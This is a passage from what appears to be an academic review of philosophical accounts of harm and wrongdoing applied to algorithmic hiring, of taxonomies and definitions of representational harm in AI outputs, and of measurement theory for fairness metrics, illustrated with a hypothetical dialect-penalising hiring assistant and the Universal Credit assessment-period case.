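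Derek Parfit, and more recently Neil Feit, argued that in such cases the events harm the person together. On their principle, the events that harm someone are the smallest set such that the person would have been better off if none of them had happened. At the haulage firm, this set is the pair of prejudices. If neither prejudice had existed, the 12 would have jobs, but the 80 people without a licence still would not. Under this principle, the prejudices therefore harm the 12 but not the 80, whereas the simple comparison treats both groups alike.

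Petersson rejects the claim that the two rejections together do harm. In the example, each reviewer would have rejected the paper whatever the other did. If the reviewers had not both rejected it, one of them still would have, and the journal would still have refused the paper. So the pair of rejections makes no more difference than either one alone. Parfit and Feit compare the actual case with one in which both reviewers approve, but that is not what would have happened. Petersson keeps the simple account and argues that an act can be wrong, or someone responsible for it, for reasons other than harm.

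His argument requires the two events to be independent. He accepts that accomplices are different, because often neither would have acted without the other. Hiring software may be more like an accomplice than a second reviewer. If the firm trained the assistant on the recruiter's past decisions, the assistant learned the penalty from her, and neither obstacle would have existed if she had never marked the dialect down. Her earlier decisions then count as a harm even under the simple comparison. An auditor who tested the assistant only against the recruiter's present behaviour would miss that harm.

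The comparison also works better for individuals than for groups. If a new version of the assistant causes ten dialect speakers to miss out on jobs but gets ten others from the same group hired, the group's hiring rate stays the same even though ten people are worse off. A group can also suffer a loss that no single decision causes. If many employers mark the dialect down, parents may press their children to stop speaking it, and they would do so whatever score any one applicant received.

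### Harming people and wronging them

Feinberg, in *Harm and Self-Interest*, makes the comparison more specific by describing what people can lose. Someone harms a person by thwarting one of that person's interests, and people have an interest in whatever they stand to gain or lose by. Wanting something does not by itself give a person an interest in it. However badly football fans want their team to win, few have an interest in its victory unless they have bet on it, and people are often disappointed without being harmed. People can also have an interest in something they do not want, such as their health.

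On this account, a low score harms an applicant if it damages her prospects, but not if it only hurts her feelings. If the haulage firm shares its scores with other employers, the penalty could set back even the 80 people without a licence, who may apply for warehouse work next. A metric would therefore have to track how the score is used after the firm has finished with it. It would also have to establish what people have at stake, and asking them may not be enough. Diberardino and colleagues point out that people adapt their preferences to their circumstances, so a dialect speaker who gave up hope of office work long ago may not feel its loss.

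In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg distinguishes harming people from wronging them, which means treating them in an unjust and morally indefensible way. Someone who injures an unprovoked attacker in self-defence has harmed the attacker but not wronged him.

Diberardino and colleagues apply the distinction between wronging and harming to algorithms. In one of their cases, a qualified job seeker applies to two companies, and Company A's algorithm unjustly rejects her because she belongs to a protected class. She gladly takes a job at Company B, and she dislikes Company A so much that she would have refused an offer from it. The rejection wrongs her without necessarily harming her. Conversely, a system that justifiably selects an employee for redundancy may harm him badly without wronging him.

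On this view, the haulage firm wrongs all 100 dialect speakers if it has no good reason to mark a lorry driver down for dialect. To detect this wrong, a metric would have to cover the reasons for a score as well as its consequences. Running each answer through the assistant in both forms of speech would show that dialect lowers the score, but someone would still have to argue from the nature of the work that dialect is irrelevant to the job. That argument would be harder to make for an emergency call handler whom many callers could not understand.

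Diberardino and colleagues criticise earlier writers on algorithms for defining harm as a wrongful setback to interests, which they think conflates harming people with wronging them. This seems a little harsh, because Feinberg himself counted only wrongful setbacks as harms when he discussed criminal law, where he wanted to identify harms that could justify punishment. An auditor who used his legal definition would have to conclude that the hiring assistant harmed nobody, since its penalty alone set back nobody's interests.

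The idea of a wrong also needs to be made more specific. Employers penalize applicants for many things, including poor spelling and late applications, and calling the dialect penalty morally indefensible does not explain why it is worse than those other penalties.

### Treating people as inferiors

In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Deborah Hellman argues that a distinction between people is wrong when it demeans any of those affected, whether or not anyone loses anything by it. She rejects prejudice, stereotyping and departure from merit as explanations of why some distinctions are wrong and others are harmless. In her view, demeaning people means treating them as having lower moral worth, which takes some power or status. Whether an act demeans depends on its meaning in its society, whatever the person doing it intended. A head teacher who seats pupils by surname demeans nobody,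 but seating black pupils on one side of the hall and white pupils on the other is demeaning even if the seats are equally good.

An employer has power over applicants. Where many people take the dialect as a sign of low intelligence, a firm that marks its speakers down for competence repeats that insult. It demeans the 80 people without a licence as much as the 12 with one, even though it would have rejected the 80 anyway. Measuring this harm would require both the eight-point gap and evidence of what the gap expresses, such as the history of the dialect and the label on the score. The label matters because taking eight points off for "competence" may not be the same insult as taking eight points off for "use of the standard language".

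People can disagree about what a practice means, and measurement may not settle the disagreement. Hellman's account also leaves out some serious losses. If the assistant marked people down for the file format of their recordings, far more of them might miss out on a job than did because of the dialect penalty, but nobody regards the users of a file format as inferior.

Nancy Fraser looks for harm in patterns across institutions rather than in the message of a single act. In *Redistribution or Recognition?* (2003), a book-length debate with Axel Honneth, she argues that justice requires both a fair distribution of resources and equal recognition, and that neither can replace the other. A black banker on Wall Street who cannot get a taxi to stop for him has plenty of money but lacks recognition. A skilled white factory worker who loses his job in a speculative merger has the opposite problem.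 People lack recognition in Fraser's sense when institutions work on assumptions about their worth that prevent them from taking part in social life as equals, whether or not their feelings are hurt.

On Fraser's account, the assistant turns the common assumption that standard speech shows ability into a hiring rule, which is unjust even if no one is denied a job as a result. A metric would have to record who gets work and pay separately from which assumptions about speech appear in scoring guides, training manuals and promotion rules. Fraser would have less to say about one small firm with an eccentric dislike of a particular accent, because that dislike isn't part of a wider pattern.

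In *From Redistribution to Recognition?* (1995), Fraser also warns that a remedy for one injustice can aggravate the other. Repeatedly reallocating goods to a disadvantaged group, she argues, can make its members look deficient and in need of endless favours. The haulage firm could stop deducting eight points, or it could keep the deduction and add an eight-point "dialect allowance". Every applicant would get the same score either way, but the allowance would mark some of them as needing special help, a difference that comparing scores or hiring rates could not reveal.

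Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) attacks the theory that justice means compensating people for bad luck. She satirises it by imagining a State Equality Board that sends out cheques with letters telling recipients they are untalented or ugly. The letters would be an insult even if the sums were exactly right. For Anderson, the aim of equality is to end oppression and let people live together as equals, which includes being able to choose an occupation and have others recognise their work.

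Her account focuses on the relationship between the firm and the people it judges. A metric based on it would have to cover whether applicants can see and challenge their scores, whether they feel they must hide their dialect, and how supervisors treat the eight who got in. *Not all biases are bad*, a paper on machine learning in radiology, takes the same approach to patients. It argues that an algorithm can be unjust if its purpose undermines equal respect, whether or not it is biased in the technical sense, and that dismissing people's concerns about an algorithm can itself be unjust. This relational view offers less guidance on differences in pay that leave everyone able to stand as an equal, so an auditor who relied on it alone might overlook them.

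### Being believed

Scoring an interview partly involves deciding how far to believe the applicant. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) is about wrongs done to people in their capacity as knowers. She uses the term testimonial injustice for cases where prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves, and says that accent, among other things, can have this effect. If a dialect speaker tells the assistant that she has driven refrigerated loads for six years, and gets less credit than someone who says the same in the standard language, the firm has failed to treat her as a reliable source about her own life. This is true even if she could not have had the job because she had let her licence lapse.

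Fricker's other kind, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when people cannot make sense of an experience because their society has no adequate concept for it. Her main example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she could cite only "personal reasons" for leaving, and the authorities refused her claim. Wood and the women who took up her case later settled on the name "sexual harassment". An applicant who is automatically rejected is in a comparable position if neither she nor the firm has the concept of a dialect penalty. If the firm knows about the penalty and doesn't tell her, her problem is secrecy rather than a missing concept.

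A metric for testimonial injustice would compare how credible the assistant rates the same factual claim in each form of speech, separately from any marks for style. For hermeneutical injustice, an auditor would examine complaints, particularly whether the complaint form has a category that fits them. Fricker's account is harder to apply to software because it traces testimonial injustice to a prejudice in the hearer, and the assistant may hold no beliefs about anyone. If so, the injustice must lie with the people who built the assistant or who rely on its scores. Much of what an interview score covers, such as warmth or fluency, also doesn't depend on whether the speaker is believed.

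### Injustice without a culprit

Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) gives a reason to reconsider whether the 80 people without a licence have a weaker complaint than the other 12, as has seemed so far. Young describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. She finds another that she can just afford, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, and she has spent her savings on a car to get to work. She faces homelessness although the developer, the landlord and the letting agents have all behaved lawfully and even decently. Young calls this structural injustice, in which social processes put large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while giving others wide opportunities.

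Perhaps the 80 lack a licence because their families cannot afford lessons, and their families are poor because schools and employers penalised their parents for speaking the same dialect. The fact that they would have been rejected anyway is then part of the injustice and does not excuse the firm. A metric for this injustice would have to cover a whole labour market over many years, including who can afford a licence and how many kinds of work are open to dialect speakers. *Precision justice* discusses a similar proposal by the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who wants tools that evaluate how institutions produce risk instead of assessing the risk of individuals.

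Such a metric would also count how many firms use the same assistant. *Dynamics of Social Harms in an Algorithmic Context* argues that algorithms may not change which harms arise, but do change how and to what extent they arise, and who suffers them. A dialect speaker who applies to 30 firms might have some chance of work if the recruiters have different prejudices, but if the firms all use one assistant, an applicant who fails at the first will probably fail at the rest.

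Young's theory is less useful for assessing any one firm's contribution. She keeps ordinary blame for people who commit identifiable wrongs, and adds a forward-looking responsibility shared by everyone whose actions help maintain the structure. The haulage firm would therefore have a duty to work with others to change the structure, but a court could not use the theory to determine how much of the applicants' disadvantage the assistant caused.

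### Birhane's relational ethics

*Algorithmic injustice* (Birhane, 2021) applies several of these ideas to data science. Birhane contrasts a "rational" view, in which people seek certain and general knowledge from a distance, with a "relational" one, in which people exist and come to know things through their connections with others. Her sources include black feminist thought, the African philosophy of ubuntu, and enactive cognitive science, which treats knowing as something people do as they engage with their surroundings.

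Birhane therefore thinks work on injustice should begin with the people who suffer most from a system, because they are better placed than its designers to recognise harm. She also wants researchers to understand a pattern before using it to make predictions. She denies that bias is a departure from one correct description of the world. For example, an engineer who treats the standard language as correct and the dialect as an error to remove from the recordings might close the eight-point gap, but would build the dialect's long-standing lower status into the system. Birhane would ask what the assistant is for, who benefits from it, and why dialect speakers fail.

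Birhane says she is not offering a list of solutions, and she thinks that examining what a system does is usually more important than giving it a fairness metric. As evidence, she values testimony from the people most affected and signs that their material conditions have improved. However, she concedes that algorithmic harms may be invisible to both designers and communities. The haulage applicants, for example, never see their scores and know only that the firm rejected them. They would need a controlled numerical comparison, made at a distance, to discover the penalty. Dialect speakers may also disagree about whether employers should accept the dialect or the standard language should be taught better. Birhane leaves such difficulties to continuing negotiation between communities and data workers.

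### Do wide notions of harm condemn too much?

An obvious objection is that harm has become too broad a category to be useful. Feinberg had a practical reason to define it carefully, since most writers accept the prevention of harm as a legitimate aim of coercive law. If every sign of low status and every contribution to an unjust structure counts as harm, the state could interfere almost anywhere. It could interfere with any examination, because examinations rank people, and with any employer who asks for a licence, because the employer takes part in a society where some people cannot afford one.

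The wide notions can also blur differences between victims. Diberardino and colleagues discuss a hospital algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were. They argue that it also wronged the white patients, who received extra care as a result, because it treated everyone within an unjust system. If both groups were wronged, the hospital can no longer decide whom to help first by asking who was wronged. Diberardino and colleagues can still distinguish the groups, but only by appealing to harm, which they say fell heavily on the Black patients.

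*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* illustrates the political side of the objection with a bank whose algorithm grants fewer loans to an ethnic minority, adding to racial inequality in wealth. The lending gap disappears once the bank allows for income, assets, education and credit history, on which the minority does worse because of discrimination elsewhere. Some people will call the algorithm unbiased because its predictions are accurate, while others will call it biased because of its effect on the minority. The paper opposes imposing an egalitarian account of bias on people who do not share it. A regulator who used Young's theory to define biased lending would be imposing such an account.

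Part of the reply is that the narrow notion is not very precise either. The philosopher Ben Bradley reviewed the counterexamples to every account of harm and concluded that the concept should "go the way of phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning released. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* resists this conclusion and proposes that harming people means adversely affecting their well-being, but an auditor would still have to decide what well-being is. The comparative account can also count too few things as harm. At the haulage firm, it implies that neither of two prejudiced gatekeepers harmed the 12 qualified people who were kept out of work, because either gatekeeper alone would have kept them out.

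A better reply is to distinguish between harms, wrongs and structural injustices. All three can matter, but they do not all call for the same response, and only some of them justify coercion. The wider accounts also exclude some cases. Hellman requires a demeaning social meaning, Fraser an institutional pattern and Young a systematic threat to a large group. A reversing test for lorry drivers would normally meet none of these conditions, even though it ranks people and some of them fail. Diberardino and colleagues say that designers should first avoid wrongful harms, then any systematic harms they can foresee, and that nobody should build a system they can reasonably expect to wrong people.

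This reply answers the charge of imprecision better than the charge of condemning too much. An auditor could use it to tell the haulage firm that its assistant wrongs 100 people, that its hiring process as a whole has deprived 12 of them of a job, and that the other 80 may have a complaint against a much larger set of institutions. The firm could compensate the 12 without accepting any theory of structural injustice. But people who disagree about the bank's loans will disagree about the missing licences for the same reasons, even if the complaint is named more precisely.

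## Definitions of representational harm: from system output to effect on people

A theory of harm can help a tester decide what matters. To decide which of a chatbot's sentences to flag, she also needs categories defined clearly enough that two people judging the same sentence would usually agree. Such categories are hardest to define for representational harm, which involves no lost loan or job that she could count. According to *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, practitioners often cannot use the published tests for this kind of harm, sometimes because the tests do not measure what they want to know.

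### Five themes from 172 sources

In *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) compiled a broad catalogue of harms from a scoping review, a review that maps what a literature contains. They searched a large index of computing research for phrases such as "algorithmic harm" and "representational harm" and found 85 articles. They added 125 sources by following up references and searching other organisations' publications, then dropped 38 that were off the subject or had no full text, which left 172.

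Two researchers recorded how each source described harm. The team then grouped the descriptions, usually keeping the most common term, and reviewed drafts with product managers, software engineers, policy researchers and ethicists. They ended up with five themes.

| Theme | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces a social group's low standing | A search for "lesbian wedding" returns pictures of straight weddings |
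| Allocative | A system withholds resources or opportunities | A recruitment tool ranks men's CVs above women's |
| Quality-of-service | A system fails more often for some groups | Speech recognition has a word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | Technology damages relations between people, or someone's sense of self and control | A controlling former partner connects to a woman's car through its app |
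| Social system | Harm spreads through a whole society | Automated accounts create the illusion that most people share an opinion |

Definitions of the first three themes were largely consistent across the literature, while the team developed the other two as it sorted its material. The representational harms in the catalogue are stereotyping, demeaning, erasing and alienating social groups, denying people the chance to identify themselves, and reifying social categories, which means treating them as facts of nature.

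The catalogue can remind a team of harms it has not considered, but it is harder to use for measurement because some entries describe what a system produces and others describe how people react. For example, "alienating social groups" covers both an image description that ignores someone's group membership and the isolation that person feels as a result. "Alienation" also appears under quality-of-service harm, where it means the frustration of using a product that fails because of who you are. A tester can check an image description directly, but has to ask people whether they felt isolated or frustrated. The catalogue also defines stereotyping as an "overly simplistic" portrayal, so the tester has to decide what counts as too simple.

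Shelby and colleagues offer no guidance on how to judge whether a harm has occurred, and they warn against using their catalogue of harms to add up the total harm a system does. Their sources are mostly academic, English-language and Western in outlook, and leave out the work of community campaigners. They also worry that any list may stop people from imagining harms not on it.

### What a sentence does

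Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, try to separate the output from its effects. They are linguists and computer scientists at Microsoft Research, and they borrow a theory from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who argued that people do things by speaking. Their example is the question "Can you pass the salt?", which they analyse at three levels:

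- The **locutionary act** is the words themselves, in that order.
- The **illocutionary act** is what the speaker does in saying them, which here is to make a request. Its immediate consequence, the illocutionary effect, is that the hearer now has a request to respond to.
- The **perlocutionary effects** are what happens in the world as a result. The hearer might pass the salt, pass the pepper by mistake or throw the salt across the room.

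A request for salt can take many forms, including "This food needs salt!" A test that searches for particular words will therefore miss many cases of the act it is meant to detect.

Many versions of the theory identify the act by what the speaker intends, which is a problem if the speaker is a chatbot. Corvi and colleagues deny that chatbots have intentions, so they identify the act by what a human reader would ordinarily take the words to be doing. As a result, readers from different cultures may find different acts in the same sentence.

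On this account, an output causes representational harm when its effects include entrenching a harmful social hierarchy, an arrangement that gives some people more power, status or opportunity than others. The sentence "Gay people may experience discrimination in their professional or social circles" brings a hierarchy to mind without strengthening it. To entrench the hierarchy, a sentence must also present it as right, give a reason for it, encourage people to act on it, or change who counts as part of it, for instance by denying that bisexuality exists.

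Stereotyping, demeaning and erasing all have this effect. The second and third examples in the table fill in templates from the paper.

| Act | Definition | Mild example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Presents a group's members as like each other and unlike other people, and treats the shared trait as a mark of truly belonging to the group | "Women are terrible at math" |
| Demeaning | Disempowers a group by presenting it as different from others, without making the trait a mark of belonging | "Pensioners are such babies" |
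| Erasing | Disempowers a group by making a hierarchy look simpler or more uniform than it is | "Aren't Sikhs and Hindus basically the same?" |

The sentence about women implies that a woman who is good at maths is less typical of her sex. The sentence about pensioners insults them without setting a standard for being a real pensioner. The distinction is fine, and an annotator could reasonably read the second sentence as a claim about what pensioners are really like. This ambiguity matters a lot when a tester reports stereotyping and demeaning separately, but little when the tester only counts harmful outputs.

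Corvi and colleagues identify four patterns of stereotyping, 20 of demeaning and 12 of erasing. They class calling a group "so brave in the face of so much adversity" as demeaning, even though it is praise, because it reduces people to one flattering trait. Some disabled people have criticised this portrayal.

These patterns let an annotator identify which act a sentence performs instead of judging how offensive it is. Corvi and colleagues compare their approach with FairPrism, a dataset of 5,000 AI responses that people labelled for stereotyping and demeaning language. FairPrism's guidelines treat "Women are terrible at math" as very stereotyping and "Sally is terrible at math" as somewhat stereotyping. Corvi and colleagues exclude the second sentence because it is not about a group. Sally may just have done badly in maths, and the sentence does not show that she is a woman or even human.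 They expect their rules to reduce disagreement between annotators but have not yet tested this.

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 stories about a pupil who fails maths, and gives the pupil a girl's name in 900 of them. Together, the stories stereotype girls, even though no single sentence does. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework identifies individual acts and would need adapting to detect patterns like this. This gap is serious because developers could train a model to avoid crude generalisations without changing which pupils it portrays as failing.

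Some of the patterns are also politically contested. For example, Corvi and colleagues count it as erasing to say that a group "shouldn't get special treatment just because" of some characteristic, since this ignores real differences in what people need. Someone who thinks fairness means the same rules for everyone would say that the test penalises a legitimate opinion, but because the definition is written down, they can identify exactly what they object to.

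### Six parts of erasure

Erasure is the hardest of the three to detect because the tester often has to notice something missing. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2022) defined it as a lack of "adequate representation" of a social group, which does not specify what counts as adequate. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) set out six things that a tester must specify before concluding that erasure has occurred. Measurement researchers call this kind of narrowing systematisation.

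In their main example, a system summarises a news article about a police shooting and writes that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting".

| Part | Question for the tester | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what does the output play down? | The role of the police in the man's death |
| Object of analysis | Where is she looking for erasure? | The summary |
| Background conditions | What harmful pattern might the output continue? | The news media's habit of minimising police use of deadly force |
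| Base knowledge | What information should the output reflect? | The original article |
| Alternative | What would a better output look like? | "Police officers shot and killed him" |
| De-emphasis | How does the output play the target down? | "Died" does not mention a killer, and "officer-involved shooting" does not say who fired |

Under this definition, erasure occurs when an object of analysis that should reflect the base knowledge gives the target less emphasis than it would get in an alternative that does less to continue the background conditions.

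Judging a summary for representational harm depends on both the source article and who is affected. If the newspaper article never said who fired, a faithful summary could not say so either, and the newspaper would be at fault. The people a summary describes may also differ from the people it harms. A summary that plays down the role of the police does not harm the police, but it may harm people at risk of police violence. Liu and colleagues cite a similar case, in which accounts that leave out the actions of colonial states harm Indigenous communities.

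Erasure differs from ordinary omission mainly in its background conditions. Liu and colleagues describe a system's summary of an article about thieves in Edinburgh who posed as police officers and robbed foreign tourists. The article mentioned Chilean and Chinese victims and "southern European" suspects, but the summary left out every nationality. Although a tester can easily write an alternative that includes the nationalities, Liu and colleagues do not call the omission erasure because they could not identify a harmful pattern that it would continue.

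Liu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about a summary of an alleged hate crime in Florida, in which a white man told another customer that a bar was "not for blacks" and hit him with a bottle. The summary described the victim as white. They argue that this mistake continues a pattern in American media, which often underreport or misreport racially motivated attacks. In another case, from 2024, someone asked ChatGPT and Claude for three female researchers in deep learning, and both included Yoshua Bengio, who is a man. The target of the harm here is the woman whose place he took. Liu and colleagues find it harder to argue that the mistake erased Bengio's own gender, because they know of no harmful pattern behind it.

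The verdict therefore depends on how much history the tester knows. A specialist in Scottish attitudes to foreigners might find a pattern in the Edinburgh case that Liu and colleagues missed. Testers also risk working backwards. In the police example, Liu and colleagues start with a summary that seems wrong and then look for literature that explains why, and a determined tester could probably find literature to condemn almost any omission. Their method lets testers specify the parts in any order, but a result would be more convincing if the tester had written down the background conditions before looking at the outputs.

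Even so, filling in all six parts exposes choices that testers often leave unstated. Liu and colleagues reviewed nine earlier papers on erasure and found that few described a better alternative. For example, Schwöbel and colleagues (2023) asked language models to complete sentences such as "I live in" to test whether the models neglect some countries. On their measure, if 10% of the world's English speakers lived in India, a model should give India a probability of 10%. Liu and colleagues ask why this is the right target, since another tester might use the home countries of the model's users.

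Corvi and colleagues' definition is nearly ready to use, but it is about social groups, and the police summary does not mention one. Liu and colleagues' approach can handle that summary, but a tester has to define erasure again for each new setting.

### Behaviour, beliefs and feelings

These definitions help a tester recognise a bad output, but researchers disagree about whether that is enough to establish harm. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) study systems that attach descriptive tags to photographs, and argue that representational harms are harms to the standing of a whole group. When a system tags female doctors as nurses, it contributes to the lower standing of all women, including those who never see the photographs.

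A tester can look for representational harms in an image tagging system by examining the system itself. She can check for tags that should never appear, compare how often the system applies a tag to each group, compare its accuracy across groups, alter one feature of a photograph to see whether the tags change, or inspect what the model has learned internally. Each method can detect stereotyping, demeaning, erasing or reifying social groups, so a result means little until the tester specifies which harm she was testing for.

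Katzman and colleagues also show that reducing one harm can increase another. If a developer removes all gender tags, the system no longer treats gender as something visible in a face. But it may then describe a march of women suffragists as "people", "walking" and "street", which erases the reason they were marching. A social media company might accept that omission, but the developer of a tool that describes images to blind people might not.

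Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, object that most definitions in this field are "behaviorist", meaning that they define harm by observable behaviour. In their view, the harm consists of changes in what people believe, notice and feel, and behaviour is only evidence of it. In their hypothetical example, an algorithm labels a loan applicant a credit risk, and he may come to think less of himself even though the bank approves the loan.

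Part of this dispute is over the word "behaviour". Chien and Danks mainly use it to mean what people do to each other, such as discrimination and abuse, while Katzman and colleagues observe what a system does. The label is also a little unfair to Katzman and colleagues, who say that outputs matter because they can affect people's "understandings, beliefs, and attitudes". The substantive difference is that Chien and Danks want someone to check for this influence, whereas Katzman and colleagues infer it from the output.

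There are two good reasons not to define representational harm by behaviour or system output alone. First, the same behaviour can have different causes. Hatred of a group might grow because people feel more stress, because their own group presses them to conform, or because they have lost contact with outsiders, and a count of hateful acts would not distinguish these causes. Second, an output may reflect an inequality without making it worse. A model that links less education with lower creditworthiness may be describing the economy accurately. Removing the link could do damage if banks then approved loans for people who lacked the support they needed.

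*Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on how much people's reactions differ from what testers assume. The researchers asked 80 people about 80 everyday objects, showing each person some of them. Of the 23 people asked about handbags, 21 said a stereotype linked handbags with women. Nobody reported a stereotype about keyboards, although earlier fairness research had treated a link between keyboards and men as a stereotype.

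Wang and colleagues randomly assigned people to see image search results with different kinds of error, such as a photograph of a woman wrongly labelled as containing an oven. Errors that reinforced a stereotype made people feel worse, women more so than men, but had little immediate effect on beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. The errors were therefore harmful under a definition that includes hurt feelings, but did almost no harm under one that requires a change in how people see women. The experiment did not measure the effect of seeing such results for years.

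Men tended to find it more harmful when the system wrongly detected cosmetics in pictures of men than in pictures of women, possibly because it threatened their sense of masculinity. A company that measured harm by feelings alone would therefore fix those errors first, and would in effect protect the norm that men do not wear make-up. Wang and colleagues conclude that harm cannot be the only guide to what to fix. Feinberg's distinction between hurt feelings and damaged interests supports the same conclusion.

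Corvi and colleagues answer that the two sides are studying different things. Stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are acts, while the stress and self-doubt that Chien and Danks describe are effects, so the two lists complement each other. This distinction clears up much of the confusion, but it does not settle whether the act alone counts as a harm. Corvi and colleagues hold that an act entrenches a hierarchy as soon as the system produces the output, while changes in belief or feeling may come later. On this view, an annotator who finds the act has found a harm without checking whether it affected anyone. That is plausible for a sentence that millions of people read, but one that only the annotator sees can hardly entrench anything. It seems safer to treat the act as a warning of harm and leave the size of the harm open until someone has studied the readers.

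### One answer, four tests

An example from Chien and Danks shows how much the choice of definition matters. A user asks ChatGPT for some famous soccer stars, and the answer includes Lionel Messi, Cristiano Ronaldo and Neymar, but no women. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot the same question 100 times and receives 300 names. She also recruits 200 girls who play soccer, shows half of them an all-male list and the other half a mixed one, and asks all of them how capable they feel as players.

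| Approach | What the tester examines | Invented result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzman and colleagues | The share of men among the 300 names | 294 are men (98%) | The answers stereotype football as male |
| Corvi and colleagues | Whether any answer performs one of the listed acts | No answer says or implies that women cannot be stars | Probably no harm |
| Liu and colleagues | Whether a better list was possible, and whether the omission continues a harmful pattern | Marta, the Brazilian forward, could have been included, and the media have long neglected women's football | Erasure |
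| Chien and Danks | Changes in the girls' confidence | Both halves give the same average score | No harm found |

Two of these verdicts could easily change. A strict annotator using Corvi and colleagues' patterns might decide that an all-male list "fails to recognize" women players and count it as erasing. The finding of erasure also depends on the base knowledge. If the chatbot should reflect who gets the most press coverage, an all-male list may be accurate, but that coverage is itself a product of the neglect that worries the tester. She would have to choose and defend a different standard, such as sporting achievement.

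The result for the girls' confidence is weaker evidence than it looks. With 100 girls in each half, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is a large effect to expect from reading one list. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, the tester would need about 6,300 girls in each half. A difference that small could still be important, since Chien and Danks point out that effects too small to matter for one person may matter a great deal across a whole group.

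Chien and Danks acknowledge other difficulties. Psychologists already have suitable questionnaires, including a four-item scale of perceived competence, but a company would have to give them to users before and after a conversation whose subject it could not predict. Some effects may take years to appear, and by then nobody could trace them to a particular chat. Many users would ignore the questions or object to giving details about their identity. Chien and Danks therefore expect that testers will often rely on behaviour as a clue to what has changed in people's minds.

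A company will probably choose which test to use most based on cost. It could count names or look for listed acts in every new version of a chatbot, and run trials with people only on the outputs those checks flagged. But then it would never study a harm that its staff had not thought to look for. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by asking members of the public which objects carried stereotypes before choosing what to test.

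## Measurement theory: turning a contested concept into a number

In the soccer example, four defensible approaches gave different verdicts on the same chatbot. Social scientists have long had this problem with ideas such as intelligence and democracy, which nobody can observe directly and people define in different ways. Their methods for dealing with it are called measurement theory. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) urge computer scientists to adopt these methods. They argue that many of the harms described in the literature on algorithms occur because developers measure something other than what they say they are measuring.

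### Constructs, proxies and error

A construct is something researchers must infer because they cannot observe it directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a person's socioeconomic status. To measure one, they need assumptions that link it to things they can observe. The simplest approach is to use a single proxy. Income is a common proxy for socioeconomic status, but it ranks a rich artist who sold nothing this year near the bottom. Some American health programmes use the cost of patients' care as a proxy for their need.

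Error can enter even when the quantity is easy to observe. Jacobs and Wallach start with a person's height, and write each reading as

measurement = true value + error

Averaging more readings brings the result closer to the true height if the errors are random and average zero, but it does not correct a tendency to read too high or too low.

The error can also differ between groups. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites, where men and women both overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. For any two groups A and B, subtracting one average from the other gives

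measured gap = true gap + (average error in A − average error in B)

Suppose the men on a site are on average 13 cm taller than the women, but in their profiles the men add 2 cm to their height and the women add 1 cm. The profiles will show an average gap of 14 cm, no matter how many a researcher collects. If everyone added 2 cm, the profiles would show the correct gap of 13 cm, even though every listed height would be wrong.

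A fairness metric also compares groups, so an error that affects one group more than another can create a disparity or hide one. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) cites evidence that toxicity measures flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content when they ignored dialect. If an auditor used such a measure to compare two groups' posts, the result would partly reflect the measure's own errors.

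### Two wages in one month

Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, shows how much damage a small measurement error can do. The benefit falls as earnings rise. Each claimant has a monthly assessment period that starts on the date of the claim, and a computer adds up the wages that arrive within it. Jacobs and Wallach describe a claimant who is paid wages of £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April. If both dates fall in one period, the system treats her as earning £2,000 a month and cuts her benefit.

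In the next period she may appear to earn nothing, so her benefit rises again. The two errors, £1,000 too much and £1,000 too little, average zero, but she still loses money. England's Court of Appeal, in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), explained why. Some claimants, including parents, can earn a certain amount before their benefit falls, and then lose 63p for every further pound. For parents who also received help with housing costs, this work allowance was £292 a month in 2020. One of the women who brought the case, Danielle Johnson, earned £472 a month serving school dinners. At the 2020 rate, the rule gives these deductions:

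| | First month | Second month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wage counted in each month | £113.40 | £113.40 | £226.80 |
| Both wages counted in the first month | £410.76 | £0 | £410.76 |

The £183.96 difference is 63% of the allowance she could not use in the month when she seemed to have no earnings. Her rent was the same in both months.

Whether a claimant had this problem depended on how her assessment period lined up with her payday. Another of the women, Claire Woods, had a sister whose assessment period ran from the 15th of each month to the 14th of the next, and who never had the problem. The government denied that the problem affected women more than men, or parents more than other people, and the court did not need to decide whether it did. If the government was right, a fairness metric that compared men with women would have shown no disparity, even though the error may have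 affected 85,000 claimants.

A check of test-retest reliability would have exposed it. This is the degree to which repeated measurements agree when the thing being measured has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers could have tested whether a claimant's income came out the same whatever day her assessment period began. They give another example from New York, where a model based on pupils' test scores gave Tim Clifford, a respected teacher with more than 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

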